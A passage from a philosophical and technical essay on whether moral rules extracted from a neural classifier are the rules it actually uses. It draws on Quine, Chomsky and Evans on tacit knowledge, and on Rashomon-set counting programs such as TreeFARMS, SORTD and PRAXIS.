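In a later paper, Baumann develops this into a sceptical argument. If even our best moral theory has an equivalent rival that is equally believable, he argues, we should withhold belief in both. He doesn't ask anyone to become less confident in the verdicts, but he denies that the theories' agreement should make anyone more confident, since at most one of them can be true and a false theory gives a verdict no support. This last step seems too strong, because a theory with the wrong explanation can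 still be a reliable guide to particular cases, as Ptolemy's astronomy was to the positions of the planets.

### Are the twins just gimmicks?

Robert Nozick complained in 1974 that such reworkings of consequentialism were gimmicky, and many philosophers have repeated the charge. Baumann's *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* (2025), a later chapter of the same book, compares the method behind them to one that André Kukla uses in the philosophy of science. Kukla takes any theory and constructs a rival according to which the theory holds while someone is observing and different laws hold when nobody is. No scientist would take the rival seriously, even though no observation could refute it.

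Baumann thinks the moral twins are more respectable. Moore, Sen and Broome had already used the broad notion of consequences or the relative notion of goodness for other purposes, and many consequentializers believe the theories they construct. The twins add no new verdicts, but they explain them differently, and he thinks this answers the charge that they are superfluous.

The charge that consequentialized theories are parasitic is harder to answer. Paul Hurley argues that if someone chooses a ranking of outcomes to reproduce another theory's verdicts, the ranking is a "fifth wheel" that explains nothing. Baumann replies that this is a problem with how the consequentializer found the theory. Someone else could have reached the same ranking independently, by adjusting their judgments about outcomes and acts until they fit together.

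This shows that one can't dismiss a theory merely because someone found it by copying. But to show that a given ranking explains anything, a consequentializer needs grounds for it besides the verdicts it was designed to match. Baumann himself wants more cases like Parfit's, in which people develop rival theories for their own sake and then find that the theories agree. So far, ethics has perhaps one detailed example, and it depends on disputed premises. The recipes are much better evidence that equivalent theories exist than that any of them are equally credible.

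### Redrawing the properties

Jonathan Dancy's case against moral principles relies on holism, the view that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another. In his example, which Dietrich and List quote, an act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but can be a reason to do it as a protest against a law that interferes in private life. In Dietrich and List's framework, holism means that adding the same properties to two sets can change how the sets compare.

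Suppose that, in a moral theory, breaking a law is worse than obeying it when the law is legitimate, but better when the law is intrusive. No fixed weight for "breaks the law" can produce both verdicts, since the weight would have to be negative in the first case and positive in the second. But we can replace this property with "breaks a legitimate law", weighted −1, and "breaks an intrusive law", weighted +1. Each new property counts the same way wherever it occurs, so the theory is now atomistic, and its verdicts are unchanged.

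Dietrich and List have a general method for turning a theory in which properties interact into an atomistic one. For every combination of relevant properties, they define a new property of having exactly that combination. Each option then has only one relevant property, so there are no interactions, and the new weighing relation copies the old ranking of the combinations. Ten yes-or-no properties can require 1,024 new ones, so an atomistic theory built this way may be no shorter than a table of every case.

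Sometimes the original properties are enough. The rule behind the network in the earlier example ("wrong if there is deception, or harm without consent") sounds holistic, because consent seems to matter only when there is harm to excuse. But a weighted sum gives the same verdict as the network in all eight cases. Harm has a weight of −1, consent +1 and deception −2, and an act is wrong whenever its total is below zero. Under this theory, consent counts in favour of every act that has it. Guarini faced a similar choice with his own network, between an account that weighs properties separately and one that treats their combination as indivisible.

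Holism is therefore hard to establish from verdicts alone. To defend it, Dancy has to argue that "breaks the law" is the real reason and that the law's legitimacy is only a background condition. He may well be right, since many redrawn properties are plainly artificial. Dietrich and List agree that holism and atomism differ in their verdicts once there is a principled list of properties, but the argument would then be about which properties belong on that list.

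Holism, if true, would not show that morality can't be codified. "Obey legitimate laws and break intrusive ones" is a perfectly good rule, and it treats lawbreaking holistically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes several forms of particularism, including one on which no finite set of principles can explain all the moral truths. Redrawing the properties doesn't refute this form either, because if there is no end to the properties that can matter, the list of redrawn properties is also endless. Dancy's entry in the same encyclopedia, *Moral Particularism*, describes a more cautious position, on which some moral principles may be true but good moral judgment doesn't depend on having them. That position is compatible with a successful codification of morality.

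### The pattern argument

Another challenge to particularism starts from how people learn moral words. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. In principle, then, one could describe every possible right act in non-moral terms and join the descriptions with "or". Both sides agree that this enormous list wouldn't be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant details and explain nothing. They disagree about whether the acts on it have anything descriptive in common. Particularists, as Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith understand them, say they don't, and that the moral is "shapeless" with respect to the descriptive.

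Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with the example of a broken promise. We judge the act wrong, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. We respond to new descriptive information like this in cases we have never met, although we learned the word "right" from a limited number of examples. They argue that if right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, those examples would not help us judge new cases. Since we do learn the word, they conclude that there must be a pattern.

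A particularist can reply that right acts share only something evaluative, which a person learns to see by coming to share other people's concerns. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu examines a related argument against shapelessness, based on the dependence of the moral on the descriptive. He finds it unconvincing and concludes that shapelessness is still tenable. A limited set of examples also fits a vast number of patterns, as it does when someone fits rules to a sample. If learners mostly agree about new cases, they must therefore share some inclination to generalise in one way rather than others. McDowell could say that this shared inclination unifies moral concepts.

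Even if the pattern argument succeeds, Dietrich and List's results suggest that there would often be several equally accurate ways to state the pattern, each treating different properties as decisive. That doesn't help a particularist who denies that there is a pattern, because all the statements pick out the same acts, just as a circle's equations in Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same shape.

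Having several statements that fit the same pattern of verdicts helps a particularist who accepts the pattern but doubts that it amounts to a principle. On one common view, a moral principle has to explain why acts are right. If two of the statements give incompatible explanations, at most one can be the principle, and the pattern argument can't identify it, because people who learned either one would use the word "right" in the same way. A codifier can therefore take the verdicts from any of the statements, but needs a further argument to establish the reasons.

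The pattern may also be too complicated to write down. People recognise their friends' faces from a pattern, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise those friends. People's ability to learn a pattern from examples is some evidence that it isn't hopelessly complex, but it doesn't show that a dozen rules would capture it.

### Agreement on every case

The equivalences in this debate cover every possible case. Portmore claims that his counterpart theories match in every possible world, and Baumann takes Parfit's theories to agree about all acts, past, present and future. Of the four rule sets in the earlier example, only A and B agree in every possible case.

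Baumann's comparison of the two ways of copying a theory includes a case closer to C, which matched A and B only on the sample. A consequentializer copies the features that matter and how they weigh against each other, so the copy should agree with the original even about situations nobody has considered. A deontologist who copies verdicts has only the known ones to work from. In a new case, such as Baumann's example of how to treat a conscious artificial intelligence, the copied theory may give no verdict, or its duties may give the wrong one because their weights were fitted to older cases. The deontologist can then revise the theory to match the new verdicts, but it may fail again on the next new case.

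Rule extraction usually copies a classifier's verdicts too, so two rule sets that match those verdicts equally well on a sample may both remain candidates only until someone tests them on a case where they differ.

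## Rules that fit behaviour and rules that guide it

Rule sets A and B give the same verdict on every test case, so no test case can separate them. The claim that a network uses A rather than B must therefore be about how the network reaches its verdicts. Philosophers of language have long argued about what such a claim could mean in the case of grammar, where two different sets of rules can allow the same sentences.

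Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark. The boys at one learn English from an old-fashioned grammar that draws on Latin, and those at the other from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Suppose both grammars allow the same infinite set of sentences, so nobody can tell the two groups apart by their English. A rule fits any behaviour it truly describes, so both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys. A rule guides behaviour only if it helps cause it, and Quine adds that the people it guides must know the rule and be able to state it. Each grammar therefore guides only the boys who learned it. Both grammars also fit native English speakers without guiding them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares such speakers to a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements obey equations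 the cyclist doesn't need to know.

By Quine's standard, no rule can guide a classifier whose only outputs are "wrong" and "permitted", because the classifier can't state a rule. Noam Chomsky believed in something between fitting and guiding. He held that native speakers follow rules they can't state, and that linguists should try to find those rules. Quine thought this implied that speakers unconsciously prefer one grammar over others that allow the same sentences. He also pointed out that the preference matters only if the rival grammars are about equally manageable. If every alternative were hopelessly complicated, a linguist could pick the simplest grammar, as linguists always had.

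Quine didn't rule out implicit guidance, but he wanted to know what would count as evidence for it. The evidence had to involve people's dispositions to observable behaviour beyond judging which sentences are well formed, since the two grammars agree on those judgments. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence "ABC" into "AB" and "C", and the other divides it into "A" and "BC". Quine argued that asking native speakers which division is right won't help, because we don't yet understand the question ourselves. Similarly, asking a chatbot whether it judged an act by rule A or rule B can't settle anything until somebody explains what would make either answer true.

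He suggested looking at which inferences or transformations of a sentence people accept. For moral rules, one could look at incomplete cases, such as the earlier one with consent unknown, where A gives an answer and B doesn't. But many classifiers require a value for every feature and always return a verdict, so this test isn't always possible.

### Chomsky's answer

Chomsky (1965) had already held that a speaker's dispositions can be evidence about the rules they have mastered, but can't be the subject matter of linguistics. In *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, a reply to Boden's history of cognitive science, Chomsky (2007) wrote that speakers' judgments "by no means exhaust the relevant evidence", which might also come from language acquisition, aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage), neuroscience or "any source".

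In the same reply, he denied that grammars with the same sentences are equivalent in any sense that matters for human language. A grammar "weakly generates" strings of words and "strongly generates" the structures behind them, and only the structures connect with thought. The phrase "old men and women", for example, has two structures, and in one of them the women may be young. A grammar that provided only one would leave out a reading that speakers understand. A moral classifier provides less evidence, because it returns a verdict but no interpretation of the case.

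According to King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, most people think Chomsky answered Quine successfully, though King disagrees. Chomsky did show that the evidence needn't be limited to judgments about sentences. But Quine also asked for explicit criteria for deciding which findings would favour which grammar, and a list of places to look for evidence doesn't provide them. The philosopher Gareth Evans worked out such criteria for a very small language.

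### A language of a hundred sentences

In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "John is bald", so there are 100 sentences. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out two theories of what these sentences mean. One has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. The other has only 21. Ten state what the names refer to, ten state what the predicates are true of, and one states that a sentence is true when its predicate is true of the thing named. The two theories give every sentence the same meaning.

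Evans proposed that the right theory is the one whose structure matches the causes of a speaker's abilities. If the list is right, a speaker has 100 separate internal states, one for each sentence, whereas the word-by-word theory requires only 20, one for each word. On the word-by-word theory, two states help explain the speaker's reaction to any given sentence, and each state helps explain reactions to ten sentences.

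Speakers with these two structures should learn and forget differently. A speaker with a state for each word could hear ten sentences that together use every word once, and might then understand the other 90 without having heard them. A speaker with a state for each sentence would have to learn all 100. If an injury destroyed the state for "John", the first speaker would lose all ten sentences about John, whereas the second would lose only one sentence for each state destroyed. So evidence can favour one of two theories even when they agree about every sentence.

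Evans thought that a good account of the speaker's brain would settle the matter. Wright replies that we would instead use the evidence about learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept. The same problem arises for artificial networks, since a researcher can read every weight but still has to decide which weights together make up a single state.

Evans called the speaker's relation to the axioms tacit knowledge, though he didn't think it was belief. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can avoid it, warn the family, serve it to an enemy or take tiny doses to build up immunity. A rat that has been sick from the food just avoids it. Tacit knowledge is like the rat's condition because it has only one use, speaking and understanding the language. For this reason, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post about the debate, concludes that it isn't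 knowledge at all. That may be right, but the causal claim doesn't depend on whether the state counts as knowledge. A network could have a state that makes it treat consent as an excuse for harm, even if it has no beliefs about consent.

### Shared losses and revision

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes an example that Martin Davies used in 1987 to show that patterns of loss can mislead. Suppose that a speaker uses the list of 100 axioms and stores the resulting meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient feed the grid, regardless of what the cells contain, and a failure in the supply can wipe out all the sentences with a particular name or predicate. The speaker then forgets sentences in exactly the groups that the word-by-word theory predicts, despite using the list.

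Davies therefore added evidence from revision. If a speaker with a state for each word discovers that "John" refers to somebody else, one change should correct all ten sentences about John. In the grid, correcting one cell would leave the other nine unchanged. Revision can also distinguish the word-by-word theory from a variant that builds the rule for combining words into each predicate's axiom. The variant has 20 axioms instead of 21, which is the "five per cent difference" in the title of Davies's paper. A change in how names and predicates combine would take one revision under the original theory and ten under the variant. The blog post questions whether revision solves the problem, since someone might invent a mechanism that revised its contents in the right groups for the wrong reasons. Still, a mechanism would have to pass more tests before we mistakenly attributed the theory to it.

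Davies later stated the idea more generally for neural networks. A process is "causally systematic" relative to a pattern in its inputs and outputs if a single mechanism produces every case that fits the pattern. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains this with a network that completes sentences about landmarks. The network might use one shared mechanism to answer "Paris" to every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, or it might have memorised the answer to each prompt separately. A network of either kind could give the same answers, but altering the shared mechanism would change the answer to every Eiffel Tower prompt, while altering the memorised answer to one prompt would leave the others unchanged.

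Davies doubted that networks could meet his conditions. The word "coffee" may produce one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns may share no feature that could trigger the same mechanism. Budding thinks similar patterns are enough, since a language model represents words with similar meanings by similar sets of numbers and can process them alike. This relaxation seems reasonable, because the criterion was always about whether the cases have a common cause. The preliminary evidence she cites concerns facts stored in one language model, GPT-J, not moral rules.

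### Wright's objections

Wright agrees that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but he doesn't see why it should favour the word-by-word theory. Someone could account for all the same evidence by keeping the list of 100 axioms and adding a separate hypothesis that one brain state contributes to every sentence about John. Similarly, someone could describe a moral classifier with a table of eight verdicts and a note about which verdicts share a mechanism.

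*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Alexander Miller's reply that anything constrained to produce the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention. Wright's objection does less damage to extracted rules than to semantics. If the note beside the table correctly identifies every shared mechanism, it already contains the information that "the network uses B" was supposed to convey. We could drop the phrase, but the causal facts that separate A from B would remain.

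Wright next objects that Evans has 20 states for 21 axioms, with none for the axiom about combining names with predicates. He points out that Evans's definitions make this axiom redundant, since anyone with the dispositions for names and predicates already knows how to combine them, yet the theory would be crippled without it. B has a similar component, the instruction "Stop at the first line that applies". It isn't one of the lines, but the list is useless without it, and it's hard to say what losing only that instruction would look like.

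Wright also finds the dispositions circular. Knowing what a name refers to means being disposed to understand sentences that contain it, provided one knows the predicates, and knowing a predicate means being disposed to understand sentences that contain it, provided one knows the names. He accepts that this may reflect how we ordinarily think about understanding words, but he expects the description of a disposition to specify what it does, and in what circumstances, without relying on the other dispositions in this way.

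Wright's own proposal begins with homing pigeons. To explain how they find their way, one could write a program that turns what a pigeon senses into directions home, then investigate how the bird embodies that program. Nobody would suppose that the pigeon knows the program's contents. Wright sees no reason why each axiom of such a program should correspond to exactly one state of the animal. If he is right, a network could embody B even though no part of it corresponds to the consent line, and its breakdowns needn't follow B's structure. But Wright admits that the notion of embodying information urgently needs clarification. Without it, we still face Quine's question of what makes it true that the network embodies B and not A.

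### Breaking rule sets A and B

Rule set A has two rules, against deception and against harm without consent, while B has separate lines for deception, consent and harm. Suppose a network has one mechanism for each rule in A, or one for each line in B, and damage completely removes one of them. The final "otherwise permitted" remains, since the classifier always has to return an answer.

| Change in the verdicts | Loss from A | Loss from B |
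|---|---|---|
| Deception becomes permitted, except with unconsented harm | Deception rule | Deception line |
| Honest, unconsented harm becomes permitted | Harm-without-consent rule | Harm line |
| Honest, consented harm becomes wrong | None | Consent line |

The two differ in the last row. If B loses its consent line, the harm line applies to a punch in a boxing match and makes it wrong, while the other seven cases keep their verdicts. Removing a whole rule from A can only make wrong acts permitted, because both of A's rules condemn. Two equivalent rule sets can therefore give different verdicts once a rule is removed, which is the kind of difference Quine asked for.

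The test depends on what counts as a part. Suppose damage can remove either a whole rule or a single condition within a rule. If A's harm rule loses "without consent", it condemns all harm, and the boxing punch becomes wrong under A too. A and B then have the same five possible breakdowns. The comparison in the table works only if the mechanisms correspond to whole rules, and a researcher would need an independent reason to think so. Wright's complaint has some force here, because A and B imply nothing about damage without a hypothesis about which parts can fail separately.

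Retraining the network could also help compare the two rule sets. B's consent line decides two of the eight cases, the honest, consented acts with and without harm. A's "otherwise permitted" covers both of these and the honest, harmless act without consent. Suppose someone retrains the network to condemn honest, harmless acts that have consent. If the retraining reverses whichever rule decided the case, then under B the only other act to become wrong is the boxing punch, while under A all three permitted cases become wrong. But retraining might instead add a narrow exception and leave the old rules intact, in which case the result wouldn't favour either rule set.

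Even a clear result for B over A would not rule out other candidates, such as the earlier weighted sum, which condemns an act when harm (−1), consent (+1) and deception (−2) total less than zero. Removing its three weights one at a time produces the same three breakdowns as removing B's three lines. One could distinguish the two by weakening a weight instead of removing it. If deception counts −1 instead of −2, the only change is that harmless deception with consent becomes permitted. Removing a line from B never changes that verdict alone. So the boxing result would be good evidence that the network handles consent separately from harm, but much weaker evidence that it works down a list.

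### When no rule set matches the mechanism

The network behind A and B is invented, and so are Evans's speakers. These examples define what it means for a system to use a rule, but they are not evidence that any real classifier meets the criterion. A network might use neither rule set, just as Quine thought native speakers used neither of the two grammars. A network that had memorised all eight verdicts separately would agree with A and B everywhere, but any of its verdicts could change without the others. If damage caused it to judge the boxing punch wrong and changed no other verdict, it would seem to have lost B's consent line. A researcher would have to break several more parts to discover that the three deception cases never fail together.

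Damage to a larger network might change scattered verdicts that no short rule set groups together. People could still use an extracted rule set with 100% fidelity to describe and predict the network's verdicts correctly, but they would be wrong to say that the network reached those verdicts by applying the rules.

Showing that no rule guides a network is harder than showing that a particular rule does. Budding notes that networks often contain redundant parts, so removing one mechanism for consent might have no visible effect because another takes over. Her cases also suggest that matching comes in degrees, since altering a stored fact usually, but not always, changed the related answers. A network might have a single mechanism for deception but none for harm or consent. It would then be reasonable to say that the network uses a rule against deception, but not that it uses A or B as a whole.

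## Counts of all the good rule models for a dataset

Training a model many times with different random seeds can show that good alternatives exist, but not how many. For small decision trees, researchers can now list every tree within a chosen tolerance of the best, which is called the Rashomon set. There are too many trees to try one by one, since 20 yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions allow about 8.4 × 10^18. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented TreeFARMS, the first program to list a complete Rashomon set for trees of this kind. TreeFARMS and the faster programs that have since replaced it rule out most trees without examining them.

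### How TreeFARMS lists the good trees

TreeFARMS scores a tree by its error plus a penalty for each leaf. If the error is L, the number of leaves is H and the penalty per leaf is λ, the score is

L + λH

and lower scores are better. The program first finds the best tree, then sets a cut-off at (1 + ε) times its score. The tolerance ε is a proportion here, whereas in the earlier definition it was an amount added to the lowest loss. Suppose the best tree has an error of 16% and four leaves, and λ is 0.01. Its score is 0.20, so a tolerance of 10% gives a cut-off of 0.22.

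The program then builds trees one question at a time and checks whether each unfinished tree could still meet the cut-off. In the simplest check, it assumes that the unfinished branches will make no errors. If the finished leaves already misclassify 19% of all cases and the tree has four leaves so far, its final score can't be below 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23. The program discards that tree and every larger tree that could be built from it.

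A stricter check uses cases that have identical features but different labels. Any tree must get some of these wrong, so the program adds the unavoidable errors on the unfinished branches to the best possible score. It also looks one question ahead, since another question adds a leaf and raises the score by at least λ. The check for unavoidable errors would not help with trees fitted to a network's answers, unless the trees used fewer features than the network.

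Hundreds of millions of trees can pass these checks, but many of them share parts. TreeFARMS identifies each branch by the cases that reach it and groups the possible subtrees for those cases by score. It can then store a larger tree as a pair of references, one to a group on the left and one to a group on the right. In a small example from the paper, the left branch has five possible subtrees in three groups, and the right has three in two groups. They combine into 15 trees, but the program has to check only six pairs of groups. One pair, which contains a single tree, misses the cut-off, and the other five represent the 14 good trees. The savings are much larger on real data, because an error rate measured on n cases can take only about n different values, however many trees there are.

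Xin and colleagues ran the program on data about credit, coupons, votes in Congress and other subjects. COMPAS, the most widely studied of these datasets, records which defendants were arrested again within two years. The approximate set sizes below are the reported running times multiplied by the number of trees found per second.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Penalty per leaf | Tolerance | Good trees |
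|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 32 | 0.01 | 15% | 1 |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 15 | 0.005 | 10% | 21,000 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 10,459 | 17 | 0.01 | 10% | 81,000 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 6,907 | 12 | 0.01 | 10% | 265,000 |
| Monk2 (artificial) | 169 | 11 | 0.01 | 10% | 106 million |
| Restaurant coupons | 1,417 | 15 | 0.01 | 10% | 440 million |

Repeated training finds very few of these trees. TreeFARMS listed the 265,000 trees for COMPAS in three seconds, and in the same time a random forest program produced only about 200 of them. So even though Zhou and colleagues' repeated extractions kept producing the same tree, many other trees could have been just as faithful to the model.

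A full list also helps explain why small changes in the data can produce a different tree, as Breiman had noticed. Such changes can alter which tree on the list ranks first. Xin and colleagues prove that if k of n cases are removed, the new best tree is already in the original Rashomon set whenever ε is at least 2k / (n × the best score). With a best score of 0.20, a tolerance of 10% covers the removal of any 1% of the cases.

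### Unordered rules

Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, did the same for unordered rules. Each of their models outputs "yes" if any of its conditions holds and "no" otherwise. The program starts from a fixed list of candidate rules that each apply to a reasonable number of cases. With 30 candidates, there are about a billion possible combinations.

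The program begins with no rules and adds them in a fixed order. It can discard many combinations early because adding a rule never reverses a "yes". If a moral rule set includes "wrong if there is harm", it labels a punch in a boxing match as wrong, and adding more rules cannot change that label. The score of every larger combination built from the current one is therefore at least the current false positives plus the penalty for the current rules. If that minimum exceeds the cut-off, the program drops all those larger combinations. On data about votes in Congress, the program took 0.02 seconds, while a version without these shortcuts took more than eight hours. Both found 364 rule sets. On credit data, the count was 2,807.

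These counts are weak evidence of how many *good* rule sets there are, because the cut-off was very loose. Ciaperoni and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 per rule and accepted any score up to 0.8. On the voting data, a model that answers "no" to everything would pass with a score of about 0.39. They chose the small problems to compare running times, and the cut-off doesn't matter much for that purpose.

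For larger problems, the number of good rule sets can be estimated without listing them all. The method imposes random conditions, such as requiring an even number of rules from a randomly chosen group. Each condition cuts the number of possible combinations roughly in half, so together the conditions divide the combinations into cells of similar size. The method counts the good rule sets in one cell, multiplies by the number of cells, and takes the median of many repetitions. On the credit data it estimated 2,810, against a true count of 2,807.

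### Faster programs

TreeFARMS requires the user to choose a tolerance in advance, and it doesn't produce the trees in order of quality. A tolerance that is slightly too large can yield billions of trees, and stopping early may miss the best ones. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) solves both problems with SORTD, a program that lists trees from best to worst and can stop at any point.

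SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a question. The best tree combines the first entry on each list. To find the next best, the program tries moving one step down each list and compares the results. For example, suppose the left-hand scores begin 0.10, 0.40 and the right-hand scores begin 0.10, 0.32. Leaving aside the penalty for the question itself, the best combination scores 0.20. The two candidates for second place score 0.42 and 0.50, so the program returns the one scoring 0.42 and saves the other for later. It finds further subtrees only when it needs them. For the last two levels of a tree, it uses a table of how often each pair of features occurs together instead of repeatedly dividing the data.

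On 30 datasets with at most four levels of questions and a penalty of 0.001, SORTD was on average 87 times as fast as TreeFARMS and used about a twenty-fifth of the memory. The true speedup is larger, because Arslan and colleagues stopped runs at 300 seconds and recorded them as taking 300. Most SORTD runs needed less than a gigabyte of memory, but one dataset took about five gigabytes in some settings.

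SORTD still slows down badly when there are hundreds of features. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, gave up the guarantee of a complete list for speed. Before pursuing a question, their program PRAXIS quickly builds one reasonably good subtree on each side. If their combined score exceeds the cut-off, it drops the question. This can be a mistake, because the quick method may have missed a better subtree. PRAXIS partly corrects for this by searching one side again with a looser limit whenever it finds a better subtree on the other.

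On data about customers leaving a company, with 472 features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTD took 34 hours. On a physics dataset with 11 million cases and 84 features, PRAXIS finished in 40 minutes, while none of the other programs finished within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. Heile and colleagues checked what share of the good trees PRAXIS found on 22 datasets for which a complete list was available. On each dataset it found at least 98% of the good trees on average, and on most it found all of them. The share is unknown for datasets too large for an exact program.

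Every tree that PRAXIS returns meets the cut-off, so its list is enough to prove that two good trees conflict. But PRAXIS may miss a few good trees, so the list can't prove that all good trees have something in common. The missing trees probably aren't a random sample, because a quick method is most likely to underrate questions that are useful only in combination, such as a question about consent when consent excuses harm but not deception.

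### How the tolerance and the penalty change the count

The number of good trees depends heavily on the tolerance, and the relationship varies by dataset. Arslan and colleagues calculated the tolerance needed to reach a given number of trees, using trees with at most four levels of questions and a penalty of 0.01 per leaf.

| Dataset | 10 trees | 1,000 trees | 1 million trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 1% | 4% | 10% |
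| Monk2 | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Heart scans | under 1% | 5% | 13% |
| Bank marketing | 8% | 16% | 32% |
| Votes in Congress | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Thyroid disease | 16% | 34% | 58% |

A tolerance of 16% gives about ten trees for thyroid disease and more than a million for heart scans. There is no standard tolerance for fairly comparing how much choice of trees two datasets leave.

The penalty determines how much lower a larger tree's error must be for the tree to qualify. In the earlier example, the best tree had four leaves and an error of 16%, and the cut-off was 0.22. Another tree with four leaves can have an error of up to 18%, but one with six leaves can have no more than 16%. A perfect tree can have at most 22 leaves. Halving the penalty to 0.005 changes the cut-off to 0.198 if the same tree remains the best, and a perfect tree could then have 39 leaves. Since there are vastly more large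 trees than small ones, the count can rise very quickly. When Xin and colleagues halved the penalty for COMPAS and also raised the tolerance from 10% to 15%, the number of trees went from about 265,000 to 10^12.

The finding of a single good tree for votes in Congress probably depends on the penalty for each leaf as well as on the data. In Arslan and colleagues' results for that dataset, the tolerance jumps in steps of about 16 percentage points, as we would expect if each step allowed one more leaf. The best score would then be about 0.063, and a tolerance of 15% would allow an increase of about 0.0095, just short of the 0.01 penalty for another leaf. The result does show that no tree of the same size comes close, but the larger trees were excluded by a narrow margin that the analyst set.

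Some of the trees that appear at 16% may also be new only in form. By default, SORTD counts trees with an extra question whose answer doesn't change the verdict, while Xin and colleagues' program leaves them out. Neither program removes all the other duplicates, like rule sets A and B, so the number of trees counted can be several times the number that really differ, as it was in McTavish and colleagues' count.

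### Differences in the variables

To measure how much a tree relies on a variable, Xin and colleagues swap that variable's values between the two halves of the dataset. This breaks the variable's connection with the outcome but keeps its overall distribution the same. They divide the tree's new score by its old one, then find the lowest and highest ratios across the Rashomon set. A variable is important to every good tree if its lowest ratio is high, and to none if its highest ratio is low.

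For COMPAS, the number of previous offences was very important in some good trees, but not necessarily in all of them. For a survey about whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar, how often they already went to bars was the most important variable in every good tree.

Arslan and colleagues tested whether a few of the best trees could represent a long list. They measured a variable's importance by how much the scores worsened when they left it out. The single best tree and the best 10,000 largely agreed on the top five variables in 19 of 29 datasets, but agreed closely on the full ranking in only five. With the best 100 trees instead of the single best, these figures rose to 26 and 17. Someone who extracts one tree may therefore identify the main variables correctly but should be much more cautious about their order.

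### Differences in individual verdicts

Two good models can also make different predictions for the same case. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced two measures that compare a baseline model with the other models in the Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one other model's prediction differs from the baseline's. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model's predictions differ from the baseline's.

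Suppose four rule sets each misclassify a different one of ten acts, so all four are 90% accurate. If we take one as the baseline, every rival disagrees with it on two acts, the one the baseline gets wrong and the one the rival gets wrong. The discrepancy is therefore 20%. Between them, the three rivals disagree with the baseline on four acts, so the ambiguity is 40%. With ten such rule sets, the discrepancy would still be 20%, but the ambiguity would be 100%.

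Discrepancy better shows what would happen if someone replaced one extracted rule set with another. Ambiguity is more useful for measuring how many verdicts depend on the choice of rule set at all. Adding models to the set can raise ambiguity but never lower it, and a single unusual model is enough to make a case ambiguous, so high ambiguity doesn't imply that good models usually disagree.

Apicella and colleagues used ambiguity to measure how much their networks disagreed. Disagreement was often greater in the smaller sets they got by varying the starting weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, behaved more like varying the order of the data, generally leaving many networks with close to the best accuracy and fairly similar predictions. Two models can disagree more than a million near-copies of one model do, so the counts of trees above don't show how many verdicts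 are in dispute.

The networks also differed in the features behind their predictions. Apicella and colleagues used four attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. Occlusion, for example, hides part of the input and measures the effect. They compared two networks only on inputs that both put in the same class, and found that the highest-scoring features could still differ. On tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest between networks with different starting weights. On images, the source of randomness made less difference. Apicella and colleagues caution that these scores don't reveal a network's internal mechanisms, so the differences are weaker evidence about the rules a network uses than they may seem.

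They also describe two related lines of work by Cavus and colleagues (2026). One uses AutoML, software that automatically tries many kinds of model, and combines the good models' curves for how each feature affects the prediction. The other uses the share of candidate models that are good as a rough sign of how much explanations might vary. Apicella and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about that sign, because attributions didn't consistently agree less in their larger sets.

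### Applying the counts to a moral classifier

None of the datasets named above consists of moral judgments. Most are tables with at most a few dozen features, and their labels record outcomes such as arrests and unpaid loans, which are noisy in a way that a network's verdicts are not. The counts are strong evidence that a Rashomon set can be enormous even when the models are short, but they don't show how many rule sets would imitate a particular moral classifier.

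A researcher could get that number from the same programs by replacing the labels with the network's verdicts, as TREPAN does before it builds a tree. A moral dataset with millions of cases is no longer too large, at least for an approximate list. The researcher would first have to turn each case into yes-or-no features, and the count would apply only to trees built from those features.

The usual percentage tolerances would also be stricter for the moral classifier, because the best score would be lower. Suppose a tree with four leaves matches the network perfectly, and the penalty is 0.01 per leaf. Its score is 0.04, so at a tolerance of 10%, another four-leaf tree may disagree with the network on at most 0.4% of cases. In the earlier example of a noisy dataset, the best score was 0.20, so the same tolerance allowed two percentage points of extra error. A smaller count for the moral classifier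 could therefore come from the stricter cut-off as well as from the lack of noise.

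## Models fitted to human moral judgments

The closest thing to a test case for rival moral rule sets comes from psychologists who wanted to explain people's judgments rather than a network's. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used 15,226,477 choices from the Moral Machine about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty self-driving car should hit. They trained a neural network to predict these choices, then added moral principles to a much simpler model until it predicted the choices just as accurately.

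The network has 42 inputs and more than 3,000 parameters. Twenty inputs give the number of characters of each type (man, girl, female doctor, dog and so on) on the left, and twenty do the same for the right. The other two give the side the car is on and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

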